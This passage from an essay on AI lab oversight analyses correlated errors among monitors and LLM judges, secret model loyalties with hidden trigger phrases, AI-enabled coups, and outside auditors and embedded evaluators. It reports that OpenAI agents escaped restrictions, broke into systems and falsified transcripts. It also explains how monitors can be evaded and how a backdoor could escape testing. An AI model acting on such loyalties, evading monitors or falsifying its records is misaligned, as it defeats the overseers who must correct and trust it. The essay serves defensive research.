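A system can have independent parties and still count them incorrectly. In July 2026 the maintainers of sigstore-go, a library for checking Sigstore software signatures, disclosed such a flaw. Users could require proofs from two or more transparency logs, so that one compromised log would not be enough. But GitLab's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) explains that the library counted valid entries, or valid routes to a certificate, instead of distinct logs. One compromised log could therefore meet the requirement by forging two entries with different numbers.

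Version 1.2.0 fixed the flaw. Cosign, Sigstore's own signing tool, was unaffected because it required only one log and so already lacked this protection.

Ordinary tests can easily miss this kind of mistake. When two honest logs each supply one entry, counting entries and counting logs both give two. A lab should therefore test its software with several valid approvals from one party and confirm that it rejects them. The same test works for witness signatures, graders' votes and two-person approvals.

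### Programmers who make the same mistake

Parties with separate owners, keys and displays can still reason the same way. Engineers first studied this problem in *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority output. The method works best if the teams make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program to decide whether radar echoes justified launching an anti-missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million cases. Individually, 23 of the programs were right in more than 99.9% of cases.

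Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle could also be 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved students from both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented shared faults. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied versions of only one program, and that voting might still be worthwhile.

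*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million cases. If they had failed independently, about 115 such cases would be expected. Many of the programs calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

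Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419. Voting corrected mistakes that only one of the three programs made, but not mistakes that two of them shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured which kinds of variety matter, using twelve models and 224 problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have given, but only 24% when one model wrote all five. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt barely helped. The most reliable pair of models did no better than the stronger of the two alone.

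Testing cannot establish independence when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli argued this for aircraft-grade software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two monitors each missed one bad transcript in a thousand, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same transcript one time in a million. Confirming that rate would take several million transcripts known to be bad.

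### Language models that make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so using better models may not remove the correlation.

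Researchers often express this as an effective number of judges. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always err together, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. The correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the figure above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models gave only about two effective votes on similar questions.

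These two studies may overstate the problem for oversight. Their questions were about how to interpret short texts, which people often disagree about, and the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people. So some of the shared errors may have been reasonable minority opinions.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Across a larger group of leading models, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and much smaller open ones was only 0.07. The comparison covered 400 pairs of answers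 and did not reveal what caused these correlations.

### Consequences for monitors, graders and reviewers

With two monitors that each miss 20% of bad transcripts, the earlier either-of-two rule missed only 4%, assuming independence. If each misses a fraction *m* and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both miss

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With a correlation of 0.56, the pair misses 13%, so adding the second monitor removes about a third of the misses instead of four-fifths. Pairing the first monitor with a weaker one that misses 40% by itself could work better. If their correlation were only 0.07, the pair would miss about 9%.

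Hossain and colleagues measured correlations in judging answers, which may differ from those in monitoring, so a lab should test its own monitors with planted cases. In 500 cases, two monitors that each miss 20% of cases would both miss about 20 if they were independent and about 65 if the correlation were 0.56. Passing this test would not rule out a shared blind spot that the planted cases didn't cover, and an agent or employee trying to get past the monitors needs only one.

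Weaker models are more useful for raising flags than for voting. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges in Hossain's test and raised majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the best three leading models scored 93.3% without them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of them. A majority rule discards a correct answer that only one model gives, which is another reason to send every flag to a person.

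Careful selection can also improve a panel of voters. Li and colleagues replaced at most two of the strongest judges in small panels with less similar ones, which raised the panels' accuracy by up to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of their diversity by 25% to 56%.

Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. It also underrates stronger models because it rejects correct answers that it couldn't have produced itself. An older model grading a newer one on a dangerous-capability evaluation could make the newer model look safer than it is. Tasks with a checkable result, such as finding a secret string, avoid this problem.

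The evidence favours including a human reviewer over adding another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This suggests that a second person is more likely than a second model to make different mistakes. It does not show that people review code better, and people also tire in ways that models do not.

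### A test of independence

A lab can examine any group of key holders, witnesses, monitors or reviewers by asking whether its members differ in seven ways:

| Difference | Evidence that it matters | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Ronin: one company's systems gave access to five keys | Outsiders need access to confidential material |
| Administrator | Follows from what an administrator can change | Duplicate staff and systems |
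| Cloud provider | Reasoning: one provider's staff or outage could affect everyone | Two deployments to secure |
| Software | Bybit's shared supplier; fewer failures when different programs vote | Each extra program needs maintenance and brings its own flaws |
| Model family | Measured, but the benefit is partial; changing company alone may do little | More computing; weaker models may raise more false alarms |
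| Legal jurisdiction | Reasoning: one court order could bind everyone | Legal work and conflicting privacy rules |
| Display | Bybit: one altered page deceived every signer | A second device for each signer |

The thefts show that a single shared cause can make supposedly independent parties fail together, but not how often such a cause occurs. The model studies provide rates, but for tasks that only resemble monitoring.

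To apply the test, the lab finds, for each row, the largest group of members who share an answer. Any three holders of a 3-of-5 key can misuse or block it, so no three should share an employer, administrator or display.

Suppose the lab gives its release key to three employees, an outside auditor and a university professor, all using laptops that the lab supplies. The holders are not independent enough by employer, because three work for the lab, or by administrator, because one person maintains all five laptops. If the two outsiders used their own machines, the lab's administrator would still maintain the other three. Also replacing one employee with a third outsider who uses their own machine would fix both problems.

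Implementing the full list is expensive. Shape of Code notes that writing *N* versions of a program traditionally cost about *N* times as much as writing one, although AI has made this much cheaper. Running several monitors still multiplies the computing bill, and every extra party with access is another possible source of leaks. Separate displays and administrators are probably the best places to start, because they remove well-understood causes of joint failure without giving outsiders access to secrets. Different employers are harder to arrange, but a company's own employees can't meet that requirement because they all answer to the same chief executive.

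## When the company's leadership is the compromised party

Suppose the imaginary lab has adopted every safeguard described so far, so its chief executive cannot sign a release alone, rewrite the audit log unseen or silence the agent monitor. The chief executive still decides who works there, and with enough time can use that power to undo most of the division of authority inside the company.

Suppose the holders of a 3-of-5 release key are all employees. People leave or change jobs, so the lab needs a procedure for replacing holders. If the chief executive arranges one replacement a quarter and always picks someone personally loyal, three loyal holders will be in place within nine months, enough to use the key. Nobody needs to forge anything, because the other holders approve each replacement and refresh the shares as the procedure requires. The same approach works for graders, reviewers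 and the people who receive alerts. An executive in a hurry could instead order a new cluster that the monitor doesn't cover and describe it as a confidential project.

Adding more employees barely helps, because the chief executive is a common cause of failure for all of them.

### Models with hidden loyalties

The most serious version of this worry involves the models themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, describe how a few people could give AI models a *secret loyalty*, meaning that the models appear to serve everyone but work for one person or group. It could spread in stages:

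1. A chief executive uses the lab's AI agents to train the loyalty into a model that does the lab's own research.
2. That model helps to build its successor and passes the loyalty on.
3. After several generations, governments and armed forces rely on models that carry it.
4. The models help their hidden principal to seize power.

Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this protection by doing those people's work.

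A secret loyalty would also defeat many of the safeguards described in earlier sections. If the agent monitor has one, attestation will still correctly confirm that the monitor runs the approved weights. Ordinary testing may not help either. Suppose the loyalty appears only after a phrase of three words, each from a list of 10,000. There are a trillion such phrases, and an evaluator who tried a million a day would need about 1,400 years on average to find the right one. The training data, the record of training runs and the model's internal activity are better places to look, but the company controls access to all three.

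No public evidence shows that the leader of an AI company has done this. The closest public example, the February 2025 change to Grok's prompt, is much cruder. Users found it because they could read the prompt, but nobody can read a model's weights that way.

Boards, staff and the law constrain executives less when agents do the work. Defenders of the present system argue that a board can dismiss a chief executive, engineers can refuse or report an order, and prosecutors can charge anyone who plots a coup. This is a good argument about any plan that needs hundreds of willing employees, but an engineer cannot refuse an order that only agents receive. Boards also depend heavily on what management tells them, and prosecutors need evidence that the company may hold. Even a board with the formal power to dismiss an executive can find it hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive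 in November 2023 but reversed the decision within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The case shows that staff can side with an executive against the board, although the dispute was not about a compromised model.

### What outsiders can hold

An outsider whom the chief executive cannot hire or fire can hold at least five things. Each depends on information that passes through the company, so compromised leaders can try to withhold that information.

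| What the outsider holds | What it prevents or reveals | How the company could starve it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key share | Prevents releases or changes that lack an outsider's signature | Supply false test results, or run the model on servers that check no signatures | Outsiders get the results from their own source |
| A witness role | Reveals a rewritten log or a split view | Leave events out of the log, or stop sending checkpoints | A public alarm when a checkpoint is late |
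| A second record | Reveals actions missing from the company's own record | Move the work where the outsider cannot see it, or end the contract | Comparison with total computing use; a long notice period |
| A right to rerun tests | Reveals false scores and substituted models | Supply another model, a weak interface or too little time | A logged hash of the weights; minimum terms of access |
| A right to be told | Reveals incidents and changes that the company must report | Call an incident minor, or let very few people know of it | Penalties, and protection for staff who report |

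Only the key share prevents anything. Under the 4-of-6 rule described earlier, with three holders inside the company and three outside, a compromised leadership needs one outsider's help. If each outsider independently has a 5% chance of helping, the leadership has a 14% chance of succeeding. If the leadership has a 1% chance of being compromised each year, the yearly risk is about 0.14%. A 5-of-6 rule would require two outsiders and cut this risk to about 0.007%, but if each holder is unavailable 5% of the time, it would also raise the chance of a blocked key from 0.2% to 3.3%.

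Those figures hold only if the three outsiders judge independently, and they cannot if they all rely on the same evaluation report from the company. A key share is therefore a weak safeguard unless its holder also has a second record or the right to rerun the tests.

A second record could also help expose a secret training run. If an outside cloud provider bills the lab for 10,000 GPU-days and the lab's registers account for 9,400, somebody has to explain the other 600. Comparing the records would catch a large hidden run, but a small amount of extra training could disappear among ordinary errors and still be enough to train a loyalty into a model.

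Outsiders should also be free to announce that they have lost access. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* could withdraw without public notice, so a company with something to hide could have left quietly. If every withdrawal is public, cutting off an outsider's access at least serves as a warning.

### Checks that go over the chief executive's head

*Internal audit* is a department, common in banks and listed companies, that checks an organisation's controls and reports directly to the board rather than to the chief executive. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI labs in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. A chief audit executive would propose a yearly plan, the board would approve it, and the auditors could examine models, release gates and the powers to override those gates. They found that governance audits cost less and stay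 valid for longer than tests of a model, because new jailbreaks soon make those tests out of date.

The auditors could be employees, an outside firm or a mixture. Gomez and colleagues note that employees pose a smaller security risk but raise more doubts about independence, and cite earlier work on how hard it is to preserve independence in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Internal audit could expose a chief executive who deceives the board, but it could not do so if the chief executive controlled the board.

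Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, explicitly addresses the risk from a company's chief executive. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, includes an industry-wide recommendation that by the time AI can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access would gain little ability to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this to require limits on staff "up to and including the company's CEO", and mentions the risk of unauthorised changes to models.

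Anthropic does not promise to meet this recommendation on its own. It would delay development to meet something like it only in limited circumstances, for example if it had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. Its unconditional plan for that stage includes the "eyes on everything" records described earlier. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could reach that stage as soon as early 2027, so the gap between the recommendation and its promise may soon matter. Its current security standard has not covered sophisticated insiders since a revision in May 2025. Anthropic said that the misuse it feared most did not depend on stolen weights, and that few employees could steal them.

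Other parts of the policy leave much of the authority with the chief executive. Together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive approves each *Risk Report*, Anthropic's regular account of its models' dangers, and decides whether development can continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report themselves only if the case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create similar risks anyway.

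Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, criticised these conditions as narrow and said the company was still "grading its own homework". Anthropic has since partly addressed this criticism by letting the Trust demand a review at any time. The chief executive cannot block such a request, but the Trust needs some reason to make it and relies mainly on the company for information.

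Anthropic also lets staff report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously and choose among several recipients. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive, although the board receives a quarterly summary of all reports. Adding such a rule would be an easy improvement.

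### Evaluators with employee-like access

Most outside evaluators have seen a model only shortly before its release, which is late if someone altered it during training. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch models during training, follow the decisions about them and talk to staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports this approach, partly because a misaligned model could corrupt its successor before anyone outside has tested either. Apollo, an AI evaluation organisation, has an interest in the outcome because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

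In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving such access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

A company can remove much of the evidence behind an outside assessor's published conclusions. On 5 November METR published its first assessment under the new arrangement, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that there were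 redactions, but readers often cannot check the evidence for those conclusions.

The value of "employee-like" access also depends on which employee it resembles. Anthropic used to promise its complete Risk Reports to all regular-clearance staff, but since July it has promised them only to at least 200 employees. It had good security reasons for this, but a secret project might be hidden from ordinary employees, and so from an evaluator with the same access. A better test is whether evaluators can request any record of training and say publicly if the company refuses.

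Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support this access for evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

### Who wrote the investigators' records

An outside investigator can be honest and still depend on the company's own records. In July 2026, OpenAI models in security tests escaped their restrictions and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the models' behaviour.

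METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied a copy of the messages that the agents had left for one another, along with about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had selected the transcripts mostly with simple text searches, and it stated that they were unredacted. It also set the dates that the investigators could examine. The investigators could request more data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

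The investigators tested the records by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the messages, which makes an accidental gap unlikely. The test would not reveal an agent that someone had removed from both the messages and the transcripts, because OpenAI had supplied both. One date in the transcripts had separate support, because it matched Hugging Face's report of when it cut off the agents' access.

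There is no sign that OpenAI removed anything, and it invited the investigators back twice to give them more data. But a company with something to hide could have followed the same procedure. In future investigations, outsiders could select the transcripts themselves from a log that independent witnesses had already signed.

### How much assurance an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would tell readers how far an audit relied on the company's word:

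| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of existing practice, with heavier reliance on what the company provides | Recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider range of systems and decisions | Not yet feasible |
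| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Only AAL-4 fully addresses compromised leadership, because every lower level leaves the company some room to deceive the auditor. METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows how much an auditor may have to rely on the company's word. For a 2025 review of a report on sabotage risk, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend, and METR could not publish the answers. Its review of the February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a less redacted version of the report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, all supplied by Anthropic. These checks give an honest company a way to correct its mistakes, but they don't prevent false answers.

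Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research and early trials that would make the two highest levels possible. Run registers, second records and inference verification seem suited to those levels, but auditors would still need to know that they had found every data centre.

They also recommend giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. If the chief executive might be compromised, the regulator's copy is essential, and the auditor should send it directly.

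### Laws on audits and whistleblowers

A company can end a voluntary audit whenever it chooses. Illinois's SB 315 will require the largest developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). A chief executive could then no longer cancel the audit, but could still choose a friendly auditor or withhold records unless the rules prevented it.

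California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of the people who could tell an auditor what to investigate. It bars developers from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks for reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter, though they may leave out any officer or director whom a report accuses.

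SB 53's whistleblower protection has limits. A data engineer who noticed strange training examples might not count as someone who works on safety risks, though California's general whistleblower law could still apply. Embedded evaluators are not the lab's employees, so SB 53 probably does not cover them. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries or damage from particular kinds of incident, so a secret loyalty that had not yet hurt anyone might be hard to fit. An employee could still report the company for making false statements about its risks.

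Whistleblowers are most useful while people still do the work. If a chief executive needs ten engineers to train a loyalty into a model, and each would independently report it 20% of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 89%. If AI agents do enough of the work that only two engineers are needed, the chance falls to 36%.

### Captured auditors, leaks and governments

Outside auditors can be captured, meaning they come to serve the company they are supposed to check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can revoke its access, and the two organisations have social ties that would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

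Money also ties evaluators to the companies they evaluate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its embedded evaluators and agrees that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the non-profit evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue as donations from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, but nothing from the companies themselves. METR took no payment for its OpenAI investigation but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits.

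The worry that companies will stop inviting investigators is a softer pressure, but it may matter more. METR admitted that this worry affected its judgement in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of entry would feel this pressure less. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and labs, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. None of these measures guarantees independence, so a lab guarding against its own leadership should have at least two auditors, with different funders, and let neither see the other's draft.

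Auditors can also leak secrets or be hacked. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and limits the most sensitive to researchers directly involved, who refer to it by codenames. Gomez and colleagues suggest clean rooms, where auditors can read records but not remove them, and access that expires. The risk depends heavily on the auditor's role. A witness sees only hashes and can leak almost nothing, while an embedded evaluator may learn enough to help a rival. But it is also much easier to withhold information from a witness. A lab could give many outsiders witness roles and key shares, give a few deep access, and make all access to records read-only.

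A government is harder for a chief executive to dismiss than any auditor, which makes it an attractive holder of a key share. But a government that holds a share is itself an operator, and its officials can also be disloyal, coerced or hacked. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people who might use AI to seize power. If a head of state and a chief executive cooperated, their combined shares could be enough to defeat an arrangement that relied on each to check the other.

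Under the 4-of-6 rule, a government with one of the outside shares could complete a signature with the company's three. The company could avoid this by requiring five of the six shares, so that it and the government would still need another outsider. The two remaining outsiders should then work in other countries, where that government would find it harder to order them to sign. They could also block every release by both refusing, and a company is unlikely to give them that power unless its competitors must do the same.
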